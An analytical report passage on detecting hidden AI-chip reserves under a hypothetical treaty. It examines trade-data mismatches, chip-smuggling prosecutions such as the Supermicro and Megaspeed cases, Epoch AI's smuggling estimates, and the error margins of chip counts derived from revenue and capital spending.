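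Malaysia's trade statistics differed widely from those of its trading partners long before AI chip smuggling began. *Asymmetry Analysis of International Merchandise Trade Statistics for Malaysia*, by Wan Hasan, Ahmad Zuhkhori and colleagues, compares the figures for 2010. Singapore reported $42.0 billion of exports to Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $18.7 billion of imports from Singapore. China reported importing twice as much from Malaysia as Malaysia reported exporting to China.

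The relative gaps were even larger for the codes that now cover AI hardware. Malaysia's exports to Vietnam and Vietnam's imports from Malaysia differed by 167 percent for computer parts and 192 percent for processors and controllers. The researchers seem to divide each difference by the average of the two figures, since none of their results for individual products exceeds 200 percent. If so, one country recorded about 11 times as much trade in computer parts as the other, and about 47 times as much in processors and controllers. The figures are old, but they show that mismatches this large can occur under these codes without any AI chips.

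According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts the total for January to April at $6.45 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would buy 258,000 H100s, more than twice the reserve.

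However, these figures come only from Taiwan's side, so they show a surge rather than a mirror gap. Companies were building many data centres in Malaysia at the time, and buyers also had reason to import chips before a new US export rule took effect in May. The US government dropped the rule just before it was due to apply. The surge justified asking where the chips went, but it didn't show that anyone had diverted them.

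### The C4ADS study of individual shipments

Individual shipment records can provide the names that trade totals lack. In September 2026, C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks and receives most of its funding from the US government, published a study of Nvidia chips reaching China. The study combined Southeast Asian trade data with company registers and Chinese government purchasing records. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

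Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives more detail from the study. Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the imports. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before American controls tightened. If that sum is part of the $13.4 million, that day accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total. Some of the expensive shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded freight, insurance or weight, so nobody can check their value per kilogram.

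Some of these routes have legitimate uses. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so chips can be shipped from Taiwan to Vietnam and onwards as an ordinary part of production. C4ADS relied on the combination of route, timing, product and recipient, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

An earlier investigation, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found one of the same companies. It used export records to identify six shipments, worth $642,060, in which a Vietnamese company sent 24 A100s, Nvidia's previous leading chip, to ELB in Hong Kong. It then used a press report to link ELB to an electronics manufacturer in Suzhou. The two studies may include some of the same shipments, so they don't fully confirm each other.

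The earlier study also shows that the descriptions can be unreliable. One shipment from Malaysia was labeled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that doesn't exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming hardware. The named exporter appeared to be a freight forwarder, and the researchers couldn't identify the supplier. The label might have been an attempt to disguise H100s, a clerical mistake or a false claim about cheaper cards.

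The shipments C4ADS found were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy 536 H100s at $25,000 each. That is about 0.08 percent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, partly because it counted only chips that the records name explicitly.

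If public records revealed the same share of the chips in the running case, they would show about 80 of the 100,000, or 10 servers. That count would be useless for estimating the reserve's size, but the records could still be valuable leads, because each might give inspectors a date, a freight forwarder and a recipient to investigate.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Smugglers can evade a search of customs records for chip names by declaring the goods under a vaguer description. On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) reports that the exporters had declared them as "computer components" and meant to send them to another Asian country. Officials valued the servers at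 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million.

Officers found another 30 servers in the same free-trade zone on 15 October. CNA's *AI chips worth US$12.1 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that this shipment was described as "electronic components" and was worth 49.5 million ringgit. Each server was therefore worth more than twice as much as those in June, so they may have contained newer chips. Customs linked both shipments to a network behind at least five cases, in which goods worth more than 100 million ringgit were seized. The June and October seizures alone add up to 102.4 million, so the others were probably small.

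Malaysia requires a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, even just to transfer them between planes. An accurate declaration would have drawn attention to the missing permit. "Computer components" is also a convenient label because many legitimate shipments fit it. Five days after the June seizure, customs found drug-laced vape cartridges hidden in computer casings in a shipment declared as computer spare parts.

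Officials described both discoveries of servers as inspections but have not said whether an informant, a foreign agency, a suspicious document or a routine check prompted them. The June investigation may also have helped officers find the October shipment. The seizures are therefore poor evidence of how often customs would catch a similar shipment, and they don't show how many shipments got through.

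The chance that customs would catch at least one shipment depends heavily on that rate. The reserve's 12,500 servers would fill 174 shipments of 72. If customs had a 2 percent chance of catching each shipment, independently of the others, it would have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. At 0.1 percent per shipment, that chance would fall to 16 percent. The chances would not be independent if the smugglers bribed an official, or if they stopped after the first seizure and changed their route. Catching one shipment would reveal a smuggling network, but not necessarily where the other 173 shipments went.

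### Reserves that leave no gap

Customs records can't reveal chips that a party makes and stores within its own borders. Huawei's planned 2026 output of a single model is nearly four times the reserve. The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China does not appear to have changed China's drive to use its own technology, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). As domestic production grows, foreign trade records will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

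A party can also import chips legally, record them accurately and then leave them out of its declaration under an AI agreement. Both customs services would report the same trade, so the mirror comparison would show no gap. The records would still help inspectors, but only if they compared the imports with the party's declared holdings.

Exporters and importers can also make matching false declarations. Geourjon and colleagues explain that customs services usually blame the importer for a gap, because exporters have little reason to misdescribe their goods. Importers can save money by understating the dutiable value. Export controls give the exporter a reason to lie as well. If both sides call a server an electronic component and give the same value, their records match.

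A government that owns a hidden stock of chips also compiles the import statistics that would be compared with the exporter's figures. If it omitted the chips, a gap would appear as long as the exporting country reported honestly. It could avoid that gap by copying the exporter's published total. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting false records if they checked individual customs declarations, because the government would have to invent thousands of entries that matched the dates, weights and serial numbers in foreign sellers' and airlines' records.

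## Known smuggling cases and the share that goes undetected

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone notices when accelerators go missing. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese buyers have since paid brokers to smuggle the chips in. The two largest alleged schemes each involve about as much computing capacity as the reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so they give some idea of how long that much hardware can move before anyone asks where it went.

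### The usual route

Nvidia sells chips to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus. An intermediary outside China, often a cloud company, orders the finished servers and states in writing that it will use them itself. The servers go to a country that allows the import, typically in Southeast Asia. A freight company then repacks them, and a broker arranges the sale and the shipment to the user in China.

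The scheme depends on the intermediary's statement, because the server maker would otherwise refuse the order. But the statement also commits the intermediary to having a certain number of servers, which an inspector can ask to see. The largest cases were discovered at the intermediary stage, although customs officers seized the Kuala Lumpur airport shipments in transit. The sizes below are Epoch AI's estimates of what each case allegedly involved.

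| Case | Earliest known official step | H100-equivalents | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | US hold on shipments to the intermediary | 141,000 | One defendant has pleaded guilty, one not guilty, and one has not appeared |
| Megaspeed | US monitoring for possible diversion, 2024 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no announced charges |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | Singaporean investigation after a tip-off | 15,600 | Charges before the courts |
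| Hao Global | Investigation by US export-control and customs agents | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |

None of these cases is known to have started with a satellite image or an electricity reading. The US Department of Commerce says "suspicious activity" prompted the Megaspeed inquiry but doesn't describe that activity, so trade data may have contributed.

### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations.

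A Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Many were assembled in the United States and passed through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan before reaching Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

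That is the only amount the prosecutors explicitly trace to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment also says that Company-1 couldn't store or use everything it was buying and that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went there. Half would be about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

A supplier could have checked whether Company-1 had the data-center capacity to run the chips it was buying. Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips, enough for 10,000 eight-chip servers. At the 10.2 kW rating of Nvidia's H100 server, those servers would need 102 MW before cooling, and more because some of the chips were newer models that draw more power. A genuine cloud company of that size should be able to show leases and power contracts covering that load.

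For an August 2025 audit by Supermicro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

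An inspector can detect good replicas by switching on servers chosen at random, but not by counting boxes or reading stickers. If one server in ten is a dummy, testing 29 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If nearly all of them are dummies, as prosecutors allege in this case, testing one or two would probably be enough. The test works only if the inspector chooses the servers and the site has enough power to run them.

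Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that he did so under a deal with prosecutors and faces sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against the other two men or show that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

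### Megaspeed's 50,000 uncounted GPUs

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that operates in Malaysian data centres through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, used as AI chips) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

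The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI converts this to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming most were B200s, a newer and more powerful chip. Some or all of the difference could have causes other than smuggling. Servers may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and some imports may have arrived after the count. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of how many reached China is zero.

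In a joint statement of 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Department of Commerce said that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges.

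On 23 November, 17 months after the visit, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying them with controlled American technology without a licence. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

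Singaporean police and customs have been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when buying servers. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, a year later, police had found insufficient evidence of any offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role. Singapore barred her from returning. Police have also been investigating whether the servers went from Malaysia to another destination, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

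Malaysian officials gave differing accounts. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix (The Business Times, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). On 13 November his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. On 14 November another minister said police had been looking into alleged diversion since April 2025, but would not say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026). The prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country.

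That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and began requiring one to export them only in July 2025. Servers could have left before then without a permit. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited by The New York Times.

In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS (the Commerce agency that enforces export controls), the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no illicit transfers. The ministry now says it "has never cleared" the company and that any visits were part of its routine monitoring. An inspector who counts the GPUs on site can confirm that 86,000 are present but learns nothing about the other 50,000.

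On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (quoted in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company did not disclose how many it owns. The census could show whether all the GPUs are accounted for if the firm compares suppliers' serial numbers with working machines and publishes the result. But Megaspeed hired the firm, so outside investigators would want to test a sample themselves.

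Megaspeed is a difficult test case for detection even if the company turns out to be innocent. Investigators knew which company to examine and had the seller's records and access to Megaspeed's premises. Yet after about two years, no government has publicly accounted for the chips in question, which would outnumber the reserve in the running case.

### Other prosecutions

The Hao Global case is smaller, but its central facts are no longer in dispute because Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

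Only part of that hardware seems to have reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s based on the plea deal. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost about $44 million, or 28 percent of the $160 million headline value. The headline values of other cases may also overstate successful smuggling, since they can include attempted exports and seized goods.

Prosecutors also charged two men in a related case. One, Fanyue Gong, allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", before exporting the GPUs as generic computer parts. His associates allegedly obtained the GPUs through buyers who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. The alleged route needed no intermediary in Southeast Asia.

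Singapore's case involving Aperia, a group of technology companies, started with a tip-off. Singapore's minister says in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* that the United States had made no request. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Aperia's managers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would use the servers. Prosecutors say two other companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. If each server contained eight GPUs, the total would be about 7,300 GPUs.

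Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty and the group denies the allegations, according to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. Investigators have not shown that the servers reached China, and these charges don't require them to, because Singapore is prosecuting the alleged lie to the supplier. Treaty negotiators could likewise make a false declaration a violation in itself, so that inspectors could prove a breach before they found the chips.

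The joint statement on Megaspeed counts 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This count covers only detected cases, so estimating the undetected ones requires a different kind of evidence.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI combined two estimates of the same quantity, one based on where chips left the legal supply chain and the other on where they went on sale. For each, it ran simulations that drew a random value for every uncertain input.

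Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may not have reached China, then raises the result to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks intermediaries like these handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, which would bring the total number smuggled to about 146,000. Across both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval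 of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging the simulated results from the two methods narrows the interval, but the narrower interval is justified only if the methods' errors are independent. They probably aren't entirely, because both methods use some of the same press reports. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published interval.

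### A detection rate borrowed from tax evasion

The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent. The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips. Estimated detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud influenced Epoch AI's choice, because it considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. It also reasons that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

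Using single figures instead of ranges shows the effect of this assumption. A total of 530,000 H100-equivalents at 25 percent detection implies that the known cases account for about 130,000 that actually reached China, less than half of what the allegations add up to. With the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, about 220,000 at 60 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent. The discrepancy between the text and the footnote therefore matters mainly for the low end of the estimate.

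The 25 percent figure is a share of smuggled computing capacity, so it isn't the chance of finding any particular scheme. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89 percent of the alleged total. If every alleged chip reached China and the median estimate is right, about 380,000 H100-equivalents went undetected. If they moved in three schemes about as large as those two, investigators noticed two of five large schemes. But they could also have moved in more than 200 schemes the size of Hao Global's, which would mean investigators noticed every large one. The estimate is consistent with both possibilities, although they imply very different chances of finding the reserve.

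Detection here also includes suspicions that may prove wrong. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs have an innocent explanation, the alleged total falls by 39 percent and only one large detected scheme remains.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI converts a closely matching version of that estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents, below its own estimate of 159,000 for the same year. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

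Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, while ChinaTalk estimates 378,000. Epoch AI also assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful B200s and B300s. Each of these differences explains about half of the gap between the two estimates in H100-equivalents.

The similarity of the three estimates only modestly supports any of them, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale method on the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates could share the error.

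### Would a state do better than the smugglers?

A government could probably hide chips more successfully than smugglers do. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise. Epoch AI reports that the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and that a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. A government keeping chips for itself would not need customers, so most of the evidence behind the resale estimate would disappear.

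Smuggling also involves people with competing interests. Suppliers want to avoid penalties, brokers can make deals with prosecutors, and a rival can report a competitor. A government hiding chips can rely on a few security-cleared staff and a classified budget. If it bought the chips legally before the agreement, it wouldn't have to lie to a supplier. A government that fills its warehouse once also gives investigators fewer chances to catch it than a smuggler who ships every month.

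However, the present detection rate reflects an enforcement system that was not designed for a treaty. BIS has reportedly suffered from staff shortages, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The brief gives no staffing figures, so it doesn't show how many more cases a larger agency would find. Sellers carry out some of the checks. For example, Epoch AI quotes a report that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia staff.

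The countries along the route also have different laws. Malaysia says it does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, though it expects companies to take them into account. If Malaysia had joined a treaty, an undeclared shipment could violate Malaysia's own obligations, and foreign inspectors could request its customs files without first persuading it to adopt American policy.

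The most important improvement would be to give treaty inspectors the right to count chips. In both large cases, the strongest sign of smuggling was that the intermediary had bought more chips than it could show or use. Inspectors could make this comparison for every large owner and switch on a random sample of machines, instead of waiting for a tip-off. That would make it much harder for a company to remove 100,000 H100-equivalents from its declared stock. It would help less against a government whose reserve never appeared in a foreign seller's records, because inspectors would have no purchase total to compare with their count.

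Inspectors would also need to work faster. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges 29 months later. That delay may be acceptable in a criminal case, but the reserve could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within a day of starting up.

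## Comparing chip sales and capital spending with declared holdings

The doubts about Megaspeed rest mainly on the gap between the number of GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. An analyst can make the same comparison for a whole country or for the world. Like other acquisition evidence, it covers stored chips as well as running ones. But chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, and the usual estimates have errors many times larger than the reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

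### The unaccounted difference

The unaccounted difference is the number of chips a party should have, minus the number it has declared:

Unaccounted difference = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips retired − declared holdings

The opening stock is all the chips in the country on the day the account begins. Retired chips are those that broke or were scrapped. The figures below are for an invented country.

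| Invented example | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 900,000 |
| Made at home | +300,000 |
| Imported | +500,000 |
| Exported | −60,000 |
| Retired | −40,000 |
| Declared holdings | −1,500,000 |
| Unaccounted difference | 100,000 |

The difference equals the reserve, but an analyst who had overestimated an honest country's opening stock by 12.5 percent would get the same result. If the difference is negative, the party has declared more chips than the estimate allowed, so the estimate must be wrong.

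Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting. At a plant that handles plutonium, they add what the plant received to what it held at the start, subtract what it shipped out, and compare the result with what it holds at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because scales and chemical samples are inexact and some material sticks to the pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, yet a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year with a 1 percent measurement error could be off by 80 kg. Inspectors have much less trouble with complete fuel assemblies because they can count them. Chips can be counted too, but an analyst who estimates their number from revenue loses that advantage.

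### Dividing Nvidia's revenue by price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it between computing and networking. Epoch AI divides the computing revenue among chip models, using hints from Nvidia's earnings calls, and then divides each part by an estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold. The table shows a simplified version of this calculation for February to October 2025, the first three quarters of Nvidia's 2026 financial year. It uses one price for each chip generation and assumes that Blackwell chips made up 85 percent of sales outside China. The rest were H100s and H200s, from the older Hopper generation.

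| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $131.4 billion |
| Subtract networking | $111.0 billion |
| Subtract software and cloud services, at 3 percent | $107.7 billion |
| Subtract $4.6 billion of H20s for China | $103.1 billion |
| Blackwell chips, 85 percent of the remainder at $40,000 each | 2.19 million chips |
| Hopper chips, 15 percent at $25,600 each | 0.60 million chips |
| Total, at 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip | 6.1 million H100-equivalents |

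Uncertainty about price causes the largest error. Epoch AI's price ranges for the two main Blackwell products run from $33,000 to $49,000. An average of $35,000 would give a total of about 6.9 million H100-equivalents, and an average of $45,000 would give about 5.5 million, a difference of 14 times the reserve.

An error in the product mix affects the total less. If Blackwell's share were 80 percent, the total would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is still more than the reserve.

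Networking equipment can still inflate the price per chip after an analyst has subtracted networking sales from revenue. Most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, and a published rack price includes the cables and switches inside. Epoch AI cites prices of $44,000 to $49,000 per chip for such racks. Dividing computing revenue by the middle of that range would give about 300,000 fewer Blackwell chips than the table does.

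Discounts matter mainly when analysts divide the total among buyers. The largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, reportedly pay 5 to 10 percent less than smaller cloud companies. If they make up half the market, the average price already reflects half the discount, and Epoch AI corrects for the rest:

Correction = (1 − half the discount) ÷ (1 − the discount)

This gives 1.03 for a 5 percent discount and 1.06 for a 10 percent discount. A hyperscaler that appears to have bought a million chips would have bought 1.03 to 1.06 million. For Blackwell chips, the uncertainty about the discount alone amounts to about 75,000 H100-equivalents.

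The billing address is a bigger problem for one country's balance. About 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which build servers for others. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end users in the United States and Europe. Each $10 billion of that data-centre revenue therefore includes about $2.4 billion for users outside those two regions, enough to buy 60,000 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each, or 150,000 H100-equivalents.

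Nvidia has provided one good check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell shortfall of 460,000 chips equals about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, even though Epoch AI knows Nvidia's sales better than any other company's. An error of 15 percent is far too large for finding this reserve, though it is acceptable for tracking the industry's growth, which is Epoch AI's purpose.

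### Reducing capital spending to its chip share

A second estimate can start from the buyers' capital spending. Large technology companies report the total, which covers the land, buildings, power equipment and computers they expect to use for years, but they don't say how much of it goes on AI chips.

Meta is one of the easier cases because it relies mainly on Nvidia. Its capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year, which was roughly $200 billion. Meta would therefore have paid Nvidia $26 billion, or 36 percent of its capital spending. When Epoch AI started from Meta's spending instead, it estimated a share of about 11 percent, or $22 billion. After subtracting 16 percent for networking and dividing the rest by $40,000 per chip, the analyst gets about 546,000 Blackwell chips from the first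 estimate and 462,000 from the second. The difference of 84,000 chips is equivalent to 210,000 H100s, about twice the reserve.

The fairly close match is weaker support than it looks, because the capital spending had already influenced the revenue estimate it was supposed to check. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11 to 13 percent partly because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending fell in 2025, which seemed unlikely during an AI boom.

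Estimates for earlier years also differ. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but never confirmed that it had. The research firm Omdia estimated late in the year that Meta had bought 224,000, though that estimate may not have covered all twelve months. The 116,000-chip gap is larger than the reserve.

The share of capital spending that goes on chips varies by company. Oracle leases its data centres and starts paying only when the developer hands over a finished building, so the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, half as much as Meta. That would suggest Oracle accounted for about 6 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Epoch AI uses 7 to 8 percent to allow for the leases. On the same assumptions as for Meta, one percentage point of that revenue bought about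 105,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, so a small adjustment for leases can change the estimate by the size of the entire reserve. Amazon's accounts are harder to use because a large minority of its spending goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google's $90 billion in 2025 included data centres for its own TPU chips as well as for Nvidia's.

Payments and deliveries can also fall in different periods. A company that pays in December for servers due in March may report the spending a quarter before it receives the chips. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, took about three months to put new chips into service in early 2025 but five weeks by the end of the year.

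Reported contract values can also lead to wrong chip counts. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, but complete racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip. The sum may have included other equipment or a later expansion. An analyst who had only the $40 billion figure and divided it by $50,000 would estimate that the site had 800,000 chips.

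The reserve's servers would cost about $3.5 billion, or 5 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025. A company could record that amount as spending on buildings without making its accounts look strange, although its auditors would have to miss the false entry or cooperate. A government does not have to publish accounts.

### Who owns 20.2 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI combined these methods to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to others.

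The world total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which fits 20.2 million only if both figures use the same unit. The holdings of the seven largest companies named also add up in this unit. Five American hyperscalers hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, and CoreWeave and xAI account for the rest of the 15.7 million.

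| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 | 17% |

The choice of unit affects how large a party's holdings look. *Chart of the Week*, an American investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reports an Epoch AI estimate that China received 18 percent of the AI chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10 percent of the computing power. Inspectors would do better to keep a separate balance for each chip model and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end. Otherwise a party could leave out powerful chips and declare a larger number of old ones instead, and the total in H100-equivalents would still match.

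These ownership figures are also out of date. The total peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on Epoch AI's data by the Russian technology site iXBT. If growth was steady, the world total reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

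The "others" category is 33 times as large as the reserve. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Tesla didn't explain how it had converted its chips into that unit. The category may also include chips that their first buyers passed on to smugglers.

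A supply estimate for a named owner isn't always independent of that owner, either. Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave are unusually precise because the company has published its number of GPUs and the power capacity of its data centres. Its figures for xAI come mainly from the capacity of xAI's known sites. Both are useful for research, but neither could expose a hidden reserve. If either company kept undisclosed chips elsewhere, the supply estimate and the company's declaration would both omit them, and the difference would be zero. The supply figure in a balance therefore has to come from someone other than the party making the declaration.

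The CoreWeave estimate also appears inconsistent. Epoch AI says the company had 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025, but Epoch's totals of about 497,000 GPUs installed and 520,000 owned differ by only 23,000. The other 56,000 would equal about 140,000 H100-equivalents if they were Blackwell chips.

### How much error the balance can tolerate

If the estimated world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents has a standard error of 5 percent, it is typically off by about 1 million, which is ten times the size of the reserve.

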